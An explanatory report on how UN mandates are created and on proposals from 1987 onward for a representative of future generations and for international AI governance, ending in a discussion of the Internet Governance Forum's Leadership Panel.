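# United Nations Proposals for Governing AI and Protecting Future Generations

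## How a proposal becomes a UN institution

Fifty-one states founded the United Nations in 1945, and it now has 193 members. Governments negotiate there, and a permanent staff, the Secretariat, carries out what they agree. Since 1987, international commissions, panels of experts and successive Secretaries-General (the heads of that staff) have urged governments to give the UN work in two fairly new areas, the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) and the protection of future generations. AI governance means the rules, scientific assessments and institutions through which governments try to steer how people build and use AI. Future generations are people who do not yet exist but will inherit the effects of present decisions. The proposals have included an official to speak for future people and a world agency for AI. Governments accepted some proposals, often in a weaker form, and refused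 others.

The case for bringing AI to the UN starts with the limits of national governments. A company can train a system in one country and offer it in a hundred others, and a government that forbids some use at home has little power over a fraudster or hacker who uses the same system from abroad. Most countries have also had little part in writing the rules, because a few states host the leading companies and tend to negotiate with each other. At the UN, every state has a seat. The Group of 77 and China, the bloc through which developing countries often negotiate jointly, says in its *Ministerial Declaration* (2026) that it represents two thirds of the world's nations. The argument's weak point is that the states with the most AI have the least to gain from a forum where every state has one vote.

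Future people have no vote anywhere. A government that depletes a fishery or rushes a dangerous technology into use answers at most to people alive now. This matters most for existential risks, which could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. Some people who worry about these risks include advanced AI among them. It is debatable whether any official can represent people who can neither instruct nor dismiss her. Governments do endorse the general idea of considering future people. In March 2026 they agreed that the UN's work should proceed "while taking into account the needs and interests of future generations", according to the resolution text reproduced in *UN 80 resolution on Mandate Creation, Implementation and Review* (Dodds, 2026). Getting them to create and fund an institution takes much longer.

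### Who proposes and who decides

Anybody can propose a UN institution, but the proposals that get considered mostly come from the Secretary-General, a panel the Secretary-General has appointed, or a member state. Only states can turn a proposal into a mandate. The United Nations' *Report of the Mandate Implementation Review* (2025) defines a mandate as a request or directive for action, set out in the UN Charter or in a resolution or decision of an intergovernmental body. It counts more than 20 bodies that can issue one.

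The General Assembly is the most important of these for this report. Under Chapter IV of the United Nations Charter, every member has a seat and one vote. The Assembly can discuss and make recommendations on almost anything, but it can't make recommendations on a dispute that the Security Council is handling unless the Council asks. It approves the budget. It can also establish any subsidiary body it considers necessary, and a proposal for a new panel or office usually depends on that power. Much of the detailed work happens in six Main Committees, each open to every member. The First deals with disarmament, the Second with economic questions, the Third with human rights and social affairs, the Fourth with several subjects, including decolonisation, the Fifth with the budget, and the Sixth with law.

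The Security Council has 15 members, five of them permanent. Under the Charter of the United Nations (1945), all member states agree to carry out the Council's decisions, so people who want strict international rules on a dangerous technology sometimes want the Council to set them. But the Council deals with international peace and security, and any permanent member can veto its resolutions.

Specialised agencies are more independent of the General Assembly. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which coordinates radio frequencies and technical standards, and UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture, each have their own founding treaty, budget and governing body. The Assembly cannot give them orders, and sometimes an agency acts before the Assembly does. According to a United Nations press summary, the ITU's Council endorsed a plan for a World Summit on the Information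 Society, with meetings in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, and the Assembly then welcomed the Council's resolution.

### From report to working body

A proposal usually begins as a few paragraphs in a report. If no government takes it up, it lapses without a vote. If some do, they sponsor a draft resolution, or the President of the General Assembly names two ambassadors to lead negotiations on one. Delegations can then remove the proposal, or keep its title and reduce its powers until the objectors accept it. Under the March 2026 resolution, sponsors of a new mandate must also supply a short concept note, which gives sceptical governments early information on the expected impact, the likely cost and the part of the UN that would lead the work.

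Much remains to be done after a resolution is adopted. The resolution may contain the new body's terms of reference (its size, its tasks, how it chooses members, and to whom it reports), or states may agree only that the body should exist and leave the terms to another negotiation, which can take a long time or fail. The body then needs funding and members. Depending on the terms, the Secretary-General appoints the members, the Assembly elects them, or the Secretary-General nominates them and the Assembly confirms them. A post can stay vacant for years after a resolution creates it. Outsiders can't tell whether the body works until it produces its first output, normally a report or a meeting.

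In 2025 the Secretariat was servicing more than 240 intergovernmental committees and forums, according to the United Nations review. Over the previous decade, states had set up more than 60 new ones and discontinued more than 50. Mandates tend to outlast their usefulness, since more than 85 per cent of active ones contain no instructions on review or termination.

### What the wording commits states to

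Each operative paragraph of a resolution opens with a verb, and diplomats bargain hard over the choice. The examples in this table come from the March 2026 resolution.

| Verb | Usual addressee | Effect | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decides | The Assembly itself | Takes effect directly, within the Assembly's own powers | Continues a working group on mandates until 30 April 2027 at the latest |
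| Requests | The Secretary-General or another UN body | Creates a task for UN staff, if the money is there | A list of inactive or duplicate mandates by the end of December 2026 |
| Calls upon, invites | States, agencies and other organs | Makes an appeal, firmer with "calls upon", that the addressee may decline | Other UN organs to review their own mandates |

"Takes note of" is the phrase most likely to mislead a newcomer. In *Meaning of the terms “takes note of” and “notes”* (2001), the UN General Assembly declared both expressions neutral, meaning "neither approval nor disapproval". A Secretary-General's proposal has therefore not advanced when the Assembly takes note of it, even in a resolution that passes without objection.

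Even a resolution with a strong verb rarely binds a government's conduct at home. The Charter lets the Assembly recommend policy to states but gives it no general power to legislate for them, so governments could legally ignore a resolution urging them to test AI systems before release. The Assembly has far more authority inside the UN, where it can create a body, instruct the Secretary-General, approve a budget and require members to pay their shares. This is one reason why so many proposals ask for a panel, an envoy or a forum. A government that dislikes a new panel pays a small part of its costs, but a binding rule might force it to change its own policy and would normally require its consent by treaty. Recommendations can still lead to treaties, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did after the Assembly adopted it as a non-binding resolution in 1948.

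### Consensus and recorded votes

Negotiators generally prefer consensus. The presiding officer asks whether anyone objects, and if nobody does, the text passes without a vote. States can join a consensus without fully supporting the text, and delegations often read out their reservations straight afterwards. Consensus gives reluctant states leverage, because a government that might object can ask for weaker language in exchange for not objecting.

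Any delegation can instead request a recorded vote, which puts each state's choice on the record. Most questions need a simple majority of the members present and voting, while budgetary questions and a few others need two thirds. Russia requested a vote on the March 2026 resolution on mandates. The resolution passed by 168 to 4, with Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Nicaragua against, according to the United Nations' *UN General Assembly adopts landmark resolution* (2026). Nicaragua's delegate complained that the pace had left too little time for consultation, and Jamaica's, who had co-chaired the talks, regretted the loss of consensus.

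Votes are common in committee. On 24 November 2026, the Second Committee voted on nine of the 12 drafts it approved, and the United States opposed several, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026). A bloc as large as the Group of 77 and China can win such votes almost by itself, but it would find it harder to replace the money of a rich state that voted no or, on AI, the cooperation of that state's companies.

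### Regular and voluntary funding

The regular budget pays for the UN's core staff and meetings, and the Assembly sets the share that each member owes. Under the rule in the United Nations' *Documents relating to programme budget implications*, no committee may recommend a resolution that involves spending without a cost estimate from the Secretary-General, and the Assembly may not vote on the resolution until the Fifth Committee has had a chance to state its effect on the budget. The United Nations' *Overview of Programme Budget Implications process by the Main Committees* (2018) describes the usual route. After a committee approves a draft resolution, the Secretariat prepares a formal cost statement. The Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions, an expert group, reviews the statement first, and then the Fifth Committee does. The Assembly adopts the resolution and the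 money together only after both reviews.

All 193 member states sit on the Fifth Committee, so governments that failed to block a new body can still oppose funding for its posts and travel. States can also agree to a task but decline to fund it. In 2024 more than 15 per cent of Assembly resolutions called for new activities "within existing resources", according to the United Nations review. Such resolutions were over four times as common as in 2000.

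The UN can also spend an approved budget only if members pay on time. For 2027 Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a budget of $3.3 billion, $40.8 million less than the year before, with the UN80 programme of cuts already under way, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026). In July 2026 the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, warned that the regular budget would run out of cash by the end of August unless more came in. Without new payments, the United States, the largest contributor, would end the year about $1.8 billion in arrears, the controller said in Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026). A long-standing rule had worsened the shortage by requiring the UN to credit unspent money back to members, including money they had never paid in. At the end of June 2026 the Assembly changed the rule for a four-year trial,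 so the UN avoided giving up $420 million in January 2027, about 13 per cent of the 2026 regular budget. Under the Charter, a state that doesn't pay loses its Assembly vote only once its arrears reach two full years of contributions.

Voluntary contributions from governments and other donors can start a project without waiting for the Fifth Committee. They made up about 80 per cent of the whole UN system's funds in 2023 and about 40 per cent of the Secretariat's. They also give donors a say over what the UN does first, since donors earmarked more than 85 per cent of their voluntary funding to the UN system that year. Donors can also stop paying, so a new body that depends on voluntary contributions from a few governments is less secure than one with posts in the regular budget, even when the two have identical mandates.

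### The High Commissioner for Human Rights

The post of UN High Commissioner for Human Rights went through all of these steps, which took 46 years. *The United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (Lord, 1995) traces the idea to 1947, when René Cassin, the French delegate to the UN's Commission on Human Rights, suggested a UN attorney-general who would take up the cases of individuals and groups before an international court. Nobody gave the plan serious consideration. Uruguay tried again in 1950 with an attorney-general who would receive petitions and present complaints to a proposed committee, but opponents dismissed that as unworkable and premature.

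Jacob Blaustein revived the idea in a public lecture in 1963, with a new title and a milder role. The High Commissioner would offer good offices, investigate when governments asked, and help poorer countries build institutions of their own. Costa Rica then made a formal proposal, which gave states a text to negotiate. The Soviet delegate called it an affront to sovereignty, and his Ukrainian colleague described the High Commissioner as "a kind of investigator enjoying extraterritorial privileges". France's delegate thought the task suited a collective body better than one person. The Commission adopted the proposal anyway in 1967, and its parent body, the Economic and Social Council, sent it on to the Assembly over the objections of several socialist states.

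The proposal then stalled in the Assembly, which put it off in 1967, 1968 and 1969. In 1970 the Assembly's Third Committee debated it at length but agreed only to adjourn, and in 1971 the Assembly deferred it again. Opponents argued that the post would duplicate existing bodies and allow interference in states' internal affairs. By 1973, as Lord recounts, the Assembly had several rival drafts before it, some of them years old.

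De Zayas, in *The United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, credits the fading hostility between the superpowers at the end of the Cold War with making possible a new attempt to create the post. In June 1993 a world conference in Vienna asked the Assembly to take up the question as a priority, which Amnesty International's *A High Commissioner for Human Rights* (1993) counted among the meeting's most concrete results. An Assembly working group under Ecuador's ambassador, José Ayala Lasso, negotiated compromise terms of reference, and in December the Assembly created the post by resolution 48/141. The Secretary-General nominated Ayala Lasso, the Assembly confirmed him on 14 February 1994, and he started work in Geneva on 5 April. The following January, the United Nations (1995) published his report covering April to October 1994.

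The office that states created differed somewhat from what Cassin and Uruguay had wanted. Early advocates imagined an independent authority who would receive complaints. A Maastricht University essay, also titled *The United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, describes how the UN built other procedures for monitoring human rights in the intervening decades, and the job became one of policy planning and worldwide advocacy. The office had 75 staff in Geneva in 1997. By 2019 it had 1,442, at headquarters and in 84 field presences.

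## Early proposals to represent future generations, 1987 to 2013

In 1987, forty years into the campaign for a High Commissioner for Human Rights, a UN commission suggested that future people might also need someone to speak for them. The General Assembly had set up the World Commission on Environment and Development in 1983 under the Norwegian politician Gro Harlem Brundtland. The commission's report, *Our Common Future*, defined sustainable development as development that meets present needs "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs". The Environment & Society Portal notes the influence of a 1980 conservation strategy from the International Union for Conservation of Nature.

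*Our Common Future, Chapter 12*, by the World Commission on Environment and Development, suggests in one sentence near the end that some countries might consider a national council, a public representative or an ombudsman (an official who investigates complaints against public bodies) to represent the interests and rights of present and future generations. The office would also watch for environmental threats and alert governments and citizens to them. This was advice to national governments, and the commission thought their legal systems varied too much for a single model. It wanted the UN to create law rather than appoint an official. The General Assembly would prepare a universal declaration on environmental protection and sustainable development, and then a convention that states could sign within three to five years.

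### Malta's guardian and the UNESCO declaration

Malta was the first to press the matter at the UN itself, and it did so twice. In September 1991 its foreign minister, Guido de Marco, ended his year as President of the General Assembly with a speech proposing new work for the Trusteeship Council, the UN organ that had supervised territories on their way to self-government. De Marco (1999) recalled in *First Arvid Pardo Memorial Lecture* that the Council would hold in trust for humanity the environment, the resources of the sea, the climate and the rights of future generations.

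A few months later, in a paper dated 21 February 1992, Malta made a narrower proposal to the talks preparing that year's Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. *Future generations must be heard*, by the Maltese Green politician Caccopardo, quotes the paper. Malta wanted states to declare that any national or international forum likely to take a decision affecting future generations must hear "an authorised person appointed as 'Guardian' of future generations". The guardian could appear and make submissions but would have no vote. Malta did not specify who would appoint the guardian.

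States kept the proposed guardian out of the Rio Declaration, agreeing only that development should equitably meet the needs of present and future generations. *The relevance of UNCED to a guardian for future generations* (Aquilina, 1998) noted that the conference had set up no legal machinery for a guardian. The trusteeship idea lasted longer, and Secretary-General Kofi Annan endorsed a version of it in July 1997. The passage De Marco quotes covers the environment, the oceans, the atmosphere and outer space, but not future generations. States never gave the Trusteeship Council this work, which would probably have required an amendment to the Charter, and all five permanent members of the Security Council must ratify any amendment.

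UNESCO's member states adopted the Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations at their General Conference in November 1997. Its twelve articles cover subjects ranging from the environment and the human genome to cultural heritage and peace. The drafters wrote about the responsibilities of people now alive, so they did not have to settle whether people not yet born can hold rights. The declaration is not a treaty, and it created no guardian or complaints procedure. States, UN bodies and others were left to promote it, largely through education. In his 2013 report *Intergenerational solidarity and the needs of future generations*, UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon listed dozens of treaties and declarations that mention future generations, mostly in their preambles, but found no binding international instrument that specifically committed states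 to protect them.

### National institutions

The commission's advice to national governments had more effect. By 2013 several countries had, or had once had, an office to look after future people's interests, and campaigners for a UN post cited these offices as proof that the idea could work. Ban reviewed the offices' records in the United Nations report.

Israel's parliament created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001, headed by a judge. The commissioner examined bills for their effects on future people, could demand information from state agencies, and claimed a right to comment before parliament legislated. Because collecting the information took time, a request could delay a bill, an effect Ban compared to a filibuster in the US Senate. The first commissioner's term ended in 2006, and parliament disbanded the commission the following year.

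Hungary went further in 2008 with a Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations, one of four parliamentary ombudsmen. The commissioner investigated citizens' complaints about the environment and could obtain information and enter property to do so. The commissioner also did research and argued for long-term policies. In 2012 Hungary merged all four posts into a single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, whose deputy took on the task of protecting future generations without a separate office.

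Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future, made up of its own members, since 1993. The committee studies long-term trends and the social effects of technology, and according to Ban it deliberates with the rest of parliament only on request. The Welsh government appointed a Commissioner for Sustainable Futures in 2011 to advise ministers and build partnerships. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 replaced this post with a stronger one, the Future Generations Commissioner, who can review how public bodies take account of the long term and recommend changes. A body that rejects a recommendation needs a good reason or an alternative, but the commissioner cannot overrule it.

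A parliament can abolish or weaken an office it created to represent future generations, and future generations cannot vote against it in response. The Israeli and Hungarian offices, which could obstruct or investigate the government, lasted about six and four years, while the Finnish committee, which cannot obstruct anyone, has survived. These cases are too few to show that powerful offices don't last, and New Zealand's Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment has investigated the government's management of resources since 1986. Hungary also merged its other ombudsmen at the same time, so hostility to this one office can't fully explain its closure. Canada gave its environment commissioner some protection by placing the post inside the Auditor General's office in 1995, but the job is narrower, made up largely of audits and the handling of citizens' petitions.

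### The High Commissioner proposal at Rio+20

States met in Rio again from 20 to 22 June 2012 for the UN Conference on Sustainable Development, or Rio+20. In March 2011, the preparatory committee had asked governments, UN bodies and outside groups for proposals. Youth organisations and a coalition called the Alliance for Future Generations led the call for a UN High Commissioner for Future Generations, who would support ombudspersons in individual countries. Some governments backed the call, and so did a conference of non-governmental organisations in Bonn in September 2011, which wanted ombudspersons at the global, national and local levels.

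The idea appeared in so many submissions that it reached the "zero draft", the text from which negotiations began in January 2012. *After Rio+20* (Mason and Scheeberger, 2012) reports that paragraph 57 committed states only to "further consider" setting up such a post, called either Ombudsperson or High Commissioner. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *The Mandate of a UN High Commissioner for Future Generations* (2012) calls that wording "too weak". Under it, states could consider the post for years and never vote on it. The foundation and the World Future Council, another campaigning organisation, wanted states to commit to a defined process that would create an independent office. According to IISD (2012), they also wanted the regular UN budget to pay for it.

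The World Future Council described the role of the High Commissioner in IISD's *Why do we need an Ombudsperson for Future Generations?* (2012). The High Commissioner would be the UN's principal advocate for future generations and report to the General Assembly every year. An early task would be to develop a UN-wide strategy for protecting future generations' interests, for the Assembly to adopt by resolution. The office would also monitor UN agencies and point out policies and agreements that made future needs harder to meet. Communities outside the UN would have access to the office.

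Several governments had asked early in the talks to delete the paragraph, and the Council spent the spring answering their questions. Meanwhile the draft grew from 19 pages to more than 200. The version of 2 June had already reduced the proposed High Commissioner to a "High-level Representative for Sustainable Development and Future Generations", possibly within an existing office, who would promote a coherent approach through dialogue. States would still only "further consider" the post.

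Negotiators recorded their positions in the text of the United Nations' *The Future We Want* (2012). The European Union and Mexico supported the paragraph. Switzerland also supported it but asked for clarification, and Liechtenstein wanted to add the word "long-term" and delete the reference to an existing office. The United States reserved its position, and the Group of 77 and China asked to delete the paragraph. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 May* (2012), written by reporters who followed the session, describes the Group of 77's position more mildly, stating that both it and the United States reserved their positions.

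Neither record includes the opponents' reasons. In discussions of a separate body, a new forum on sustainable development, Canada, Japan and the United States wanted no extra cost, and Canada warned against duplicate structures. Those remarks are only indirect evidence of why some delegates opposed the High-level Representative.

Brazil, the host, then issued its own text without the paragraph. Vincent (2012), a campaigner who was unhappy with the text, reports that a Brazilian official said it was meant to make every delegation "a bit happy, and a bit unhappy". Climate Change TV's *Rio+20* (2012) attributes the removal to both Brazil and the Group of 77. Young people protested at the conference site and lobbied delegates to restore the post, but did not succeed.

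In paragraph 86 of the final document, states said they would consider "the need for promoting intergenerational solidarity" and invited the Secretary-General to present a report on it. Maja Göpel of the World Future Council complained, in Scoop's *Rio outcome postpones action for another decade*, that governments had dropped the High Commissioner and left campaigners with a report. Mason and Scheeberger were more hopeful and saw the report as a chance to make the case again.

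### The Secretary-General's four options

The UN's economic and social department gathered experts in May 2013 to help with the report. Nikhil Seth, a department official, told them that basic questions remained open, including how to define the needs and rights of future generations, according to IISD (2013). Ban's report followed in August.

Ban's case for paying more attention to future people was partly economic. Governments often judge a policy by comparing its cost today with the future damage it would prevent, which they reduce by a discount rate for each year of delay. The choice of rate can determine whether a policy seems worth its cost. A loss of $1 million a century from now counts as about $249,000 today at a rate of 1.4 per cent a year, but as less than $5,000 at 5.5 per cent, which would justify hardly any spending to prevent it. Ban saw a solid case for lower rates, on the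 ground that the welfare of people alive now should not count for more than that of people in the future.

In the United Nations report Ban then offered governments four institutional options:

- A high commissioner would act as an advocate, gather expertise on long-term policy, and advise UN bodies and governments that asked for help.
- A special envoy of the Secretary-General would do similar advocacy with a smaller institution behind it, serve a fixed term and report to the Assembly each year.
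- The high-level political forum, the new UN meeting on sustainable development that states had agreed to at Rio+20, could take up future generations as a recurring agenda item.
- The heads of UN agencies could coordinate their work on the subject through the board on which they already sat.

The high commissioner in this list was much weaker than the one campaigners had described. The office would have no field presence, and states would report to it only if they chose to. Ban also left out the campaigners' idea that it should call out policies that harmed future people. Even so, he did not recommend any of the four. He ended the report by suggesting that states might invite the political forum to consider them at its 2014 meeting.

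The theme of that meeting, held from 30 June to 9 July 2014, was the Millennium Development Goals and their successors, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 30 June* (2014). Supporters tried to use the new goals instead. In the *Budapest Memorandum* from Hungary's Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, they backed a target on creating strong institutions for future generations at the UN and in individual countries. The goals that states adopted in 2015 contain no such target. The Mary Robinson Foundation's *Global Guardians* (2018) counted more than 200 Assembly resolutions that recognised the needs of future generations, but the UN still had no mechanism for representing those generations in its decisions. Ban's successor, António Guterres, revived the idea of an envoy in 2021.

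### Whether anyone can represent the unborn

A sceptic will object that a High Commissioner for Future Generations would really represent her own opinions or the governments that appointed her, while claiming the moral authority of billions of people who do not yet exist. Those people cannot elect or remove her as voters can a member of parliament, or instruct her as clients can a lawyer.

Supporters usually compare the official to the guardians whom courts appoint to speak for small children, who haven't authorised anyone either. Few people object to such guardians, but the comparison is limited because a child already exists, the court can look into her circumstances, and she may one day complain about what her guardian did. It seems easier to defend the more modest view that the official's authority comes from living governments, and that her job is to hold them to duties they have accepted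 in their own declarations. On that view, she needs little authorisation as long as she can only speak and advise, which is all that Malta's guardian or Ban's envoy could have done. An official who could block a law would need a much stronger justification.

Some philosophers and lawyers doubt that there is anything to represent. In the United Nations report, Ban summarised their argument that people who don't exist cannot possess anything, including rights, and that if nobody holds a right, nobody has the matching duty. One reply is that duties don't always need an existing right-holder. Somebody who buries poison in a field does wrong even if the first person to dig there is born a century later. Another reply is that the rights belong to generations as groups rather than to individuals. The legal scholar Edith Brown Weiss has defended a version of this.

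The philosopher Derek Parfit raised another difficulty in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which Ban cites. Large policies affect who meets whom and when they have children, so after some generations a country that cuts its pollution will contain different people than if it hadn't. Suppose the country doesn't cut its pollution, and a woman is born there in 2150 into a damaged but bearable world. She can't say that the policy made her worse off, because she would never have existed under the cleaner one. If the same is true of every future person, a better policy would not have improved the life of anyone the representative speaks for.

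The most common way around this problem is to judge harm without identifying a particular victim. People living in 2150 will need clean water, and it is worse if they lack it, whoever they turn out to be. This reasoning is probably enough for an office meant to prevent serious damage, but it does not help much with questions that affect how many people will exist.

Ban conceded that technology and ways of life change too fast for anyone to know what future people will want, but argued that people will always need life, health, subsistence and peace. The sensible policy is therefore to avoid irreversible harm rather than guess at future tastes. Brown Weiss's principles, which Ban also sets out, do not depend on such guesses either. Each generation should keep a diverse stock of natural and cultural resources, pass on the planet in no worse condition than it found it, and give its own members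 fair access to what they inherited.

These principles clearly rule out some things, such as destroying an ecosystem that nobody can restore. They are less useful when each option carries its own long-term risk. Nuclear power, for example, reduces emissions but leaves waste that lasts for thousands of years, so two honest guardians could read the same principles and give opposite advice about it.

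They could also disagree about how much to ask of people alive now, a sensitive question for poor countries with urgent needs. Ban argued that the poorest should not have to make sacrifices for humanity's long-term good, and that reducing poverty also helps later generations because the children of poor parents often stay poor. That leaves the sacrifices to richer people and states, and Ban did not propose how to divide them.

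## The digital cooperation panel and UNESCO's AI ethics standard, 2018 to 2022

António Guterres became Secretary-General in January 2017, when the campaign for a UN representative of future generations had stalled, and in his first years he gave more attention to digital technology. In July 2018 he convened a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, which he could do without a mandate from governments because he was only seeking advice. Melinda Gates of the Gates Foundation and Jack Ma, executive chairman of the Chinese company Alibaba, chaired the Panel. Its 20 members included several government ministers, the economist Jean Tirole and Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols. All served in a personal capacity, so ministers who signed the report did not commit their governments to it.

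Guterres wanted proposals for better cooperation on digital technology among governments, companies, researchers, civil society and the engineers who keep the internet running. AI was one of many subjects. The Panel published its report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, in June 2019. UN News' *UN makes ‘declaration of digital interdependence’, with release of tech report* (2019) described its main message as a call for a safer and more inclusive digital future.

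Most of the Panel's recommendations were goals for others to pursue. The Panel wanted every adult to have affordable access to digital networks and to digital financial and health services by 2030. It proposed an alliance to share "digital public goods" such as open-source software and open data. It also proposed help desks to advise governments on digital policy, and called for a global commitment on digital trust and security.

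On AI, the Panel asked designers to build autonomous systems whose decisions humans could explain and answer for. It called for audits and certification schemes to check the systems against engineering and ethical standards, and said that nobody should delegate a life-and-death decision to a machine. Guterres had already called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. In his formal response to the Panel, the United Nations' *Road map for digital cooperation* (2020), he noted that its position agreed with his. The AI recommendation drew hundreds of replies.

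### Three possible structures

Guterres described the existing arrangements for digital cooperation as complex and diffuse. They had no common entry point, so a developing country or a small organisation could struggle to find the right forum or afford to attend it. The Panel outlined three ways to improve the arrangements and left the choice to a later consultation.

The Internet Governance Forum Plus would have enlarged the existing Internet Governance Forum. At the 2005 Tunis meeting of the World Summit on the Information Society, states asked the Secretary-General to convene the forum, which has met every year since 2006. Officials, companies, engineers and campaigners attend on similar terms. They discuss policy but don't negotiate treaties or resolutions, and voluntary contributions have paid for the small secretariat. Critics usually complain that the discussions produce no results.

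The Panel's remedy was to add bodies that would work between the annual meetings. An Advisory Group, based on the one that already planned the programme, would pick a few policy issues each year, and a "Cooperation Accelerator" would bring together organisations working on the same issue. If somebody pointed out a gap in regulation, a "Policy Incubator" would check whether existing rules could fill it and, if not, bring together interested governments, companies and others to draft a proposal. An observatory would follow trends and direct requests for help to a suitable agency. Governments and other bodies with legal authority would still decide whether to adopt any proposal. Governments, international organisations and companies could contribute to a trust fund that would finance the work.

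The second model, a "distributed co-governance architecture", was based on how engineers set internet standards. The Internet Engineering Task Force publishes voluntary technical standards, which most companies adopt because their products would otherwise not work with everyone else's. The Panel wanted to try something similar with policy. Experts from government, business and civil society would form a network around one problem, agree on a norm and publish it. Each network would decide what to publish, and governments could turn the result into law or ignore it. Existing organisations would host the networks, and a loose "network of networks" would keep them in touch. Participants and hosts would presumably cover the costs. One weakness of the comparison with engineering is that a company may gain customers by ignoring a norm on facial recognition, whereas it would tend to lose them by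 ignoring a technical standard.

The "digital commons architecture" took its name from shared resources such as the oceans and outer space. Each subject would have its own track, which a UN agency, an industry or academic consortium, or an existing forum could lead. Participants would compare their experience of using technology for development and of the harm it had caused. An annual meeting would collect the lessons, which could in time become guidelines. The lead organisation would have the most influence over its track and would probably pay much of the cost.

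None of these arrangements could have bound a government or a company. The Forum already had a mandate, a staff and a regular audience, so strengthening it did not require states to negotiate a new institution. Guterres reported in 2020 that the Forum model seemed to have the most momentum. Some people wanted to combine it with features of the other two models, and some states were considering testing the distributed model in a country or region.

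### The 2020 Roadmap

After the Panel reported, the UN contacted member states and more than 300 organisations, and over 100 sent comments. Guterres issued his response, the *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (usually called the Roadmap), on 11 June 2020. It had eight action areas: connectivity, digital public goods, inclusion, capacity-building (helping countries build skills and institutions), human rights, AI, trust and security, and the structure of digital cooperation. He worded many of the actions as things the UN would do, so his staff could begin without waiting for a resolution.

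The Roadmap actions that needed only UN staff and willing partners made the most progress. Guterres had promised to help define a baseline for internet access, and in 2022 the ITU and the office of his technology envoy published connectivity targets for 2030. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which Norway, Sierra Leone, UNICEF and an Indian non-profit had already started, later maintained a public registry of open software and data. The UN took until 2024 to produce guidance on checking its own use of technology for human rights risks. An overarching statement on digital trust and security, which Guterres hoped every member state would endorse, depended more on agreement among governments than any other item in the Roadmap, and it never appeared as a separate document.

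In the Roadmap, Guterres identified three problems with the international governance of AI. Developing countries were largely absent from the most prominent forums. More than 160 sets of AI principles existed, but no common platform connected them. Public officials in many places lacked the expertise to oversee the technology.

Guterres proposed an advisory body with seats for member states, UN agencies, companies, universities and civil society groups. It would give guidance on making AI trustworthy, safe, sustainable and based on human rights, and its members could exchange good practice and views on technical standards. He did not propose that it set rules or carry out inspections. He never established it in that form, and the AI Advisory Body he appointed in October 2023 consisted of individuals serving in a personal capacity.

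### The Envoy on Technology

The Panel had suggested that Guterres might appoint an Envoy on Technology, and in the Roadmap he said he would appoint one in 2021. The envoy would advise the UN's leaders on technology trends and be a first point of contact at the UN for governments and companies. In January 2021 Guterres chose Fabrizio Hochschild of Chile, a senior UN official who had coordinated the follow-up to the Panel's report. Hochschild was to lead the Roadmap's implementation, according to the United Nations' *Mr. Fabrizio Hochschild Drummond of Chile*.

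Days later Guterres placed Hochschild on leave. Three women had complained to the UN's internal investigators of harassment and abuse of authority, according to sources quoted in Reuters' *UN chief puts technology envoy on leave over harassment inquiry* (2021). Hochschild denied any wrongdoing. The inquiry was still open in November 2021, according to PassBlue's *UN Signals That the Search for a New Tech Envoy May Be* (2021). PassBlue had reported in January that formal complaints were pending when Guterres named him envoy. Guterres dismissed him after an investigation of about a year. A UN spokesman quoted in Lederer's *UN terminates tech chief after sexual harassment claims* would not give the reasons because the process was confidential.

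Maria-Francesca Spatolisano, an assistant secretary-general with another portfolio, served as acting envoy in the meantime. On 10 June 2022, Guterres appointed Amandeep Singh Gill, formerly India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, as envoy (United Nations, *Highlights of the Noon Briefing by Stephane Dujarric*, 2022). Gill had been one of two executive directors of the Panel's secretariat, so he already knew the plans. In the Roadmap's first two years, its chief coordinator had been in place for only a few days. The envoy's office became the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies in 2025.

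### The Forum's Leadership Panel

Guterres adopted only part of the Panel's design for an Internet Governance Forum Plus. In the Roadmap he supported a shorter agenda, more sessions for ministers and members of parliament, better fundraising, and a "strategic and empowered" high-level body to deal with urgent issues and pass the Forum's ideas to organisations that could act on them. The Roadmap did not include the Policy Incubator, the part of the design most likely to produce draft rules.

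In 2021 the Just Net Coalition, an alliance of civil society groups, organised an open letter in which more than 170 organisations asked Guterres to drop the plan for the high-level body. They feared that large technology companies would dominate a small body near the top of the UN and gain an official role in shaping the rules that applied to them.

Guterres named ten members to the Internet Governance Forum's Leadership Panel on 16 August 2022. The Manila Bulletin's *Ressa named member of UN chief's Internet Governance Forum leadership panel* (2022) quotes a UN statement describing the panel as "strategic, empowered, and multi-stakeholder". Members serve two-year terms, according to the Forum's *IGF Leadership Panel Members*. Cerf became chair, and the Filipino-American journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa became vice-chair. Others came from the governments of India and Austria, from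 business and from civil society. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints Internet Governance Forum Leadership Panel* lists five more people who sat on the panel because of their positions, including Gill and representatives of countries hosting the annual meeting.

*Amplifying the Internet Governance Forum*, a 2022 CircleID commentary, called the choice a mix of "usual suspects" and "fresh blood". The critics' fear of a takeover by large companies now looks exaggerated, mainly because the Leadership Panel has so little power. It can publicise the Forum's ideas and recommend policies, as it did in a 2023 paper on the kind of internet it wanted, but it cannot make decisions for the Forum or the UN.

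### The dispute over who should decide

The protest letter was part of a disagreement that began with the World Summit on the Information Society. In an intergovernmental process, states negotiate and vote, and others may lobby or observe. In a multistakeholder process, companies, engineers, researchers and civil society take part alongside governments. At the summit, the argument was largely about the internet's address system. ICANN, a Californian non-profit, ran the system under a contract with the United States government, and many other states objected to one country having that position.

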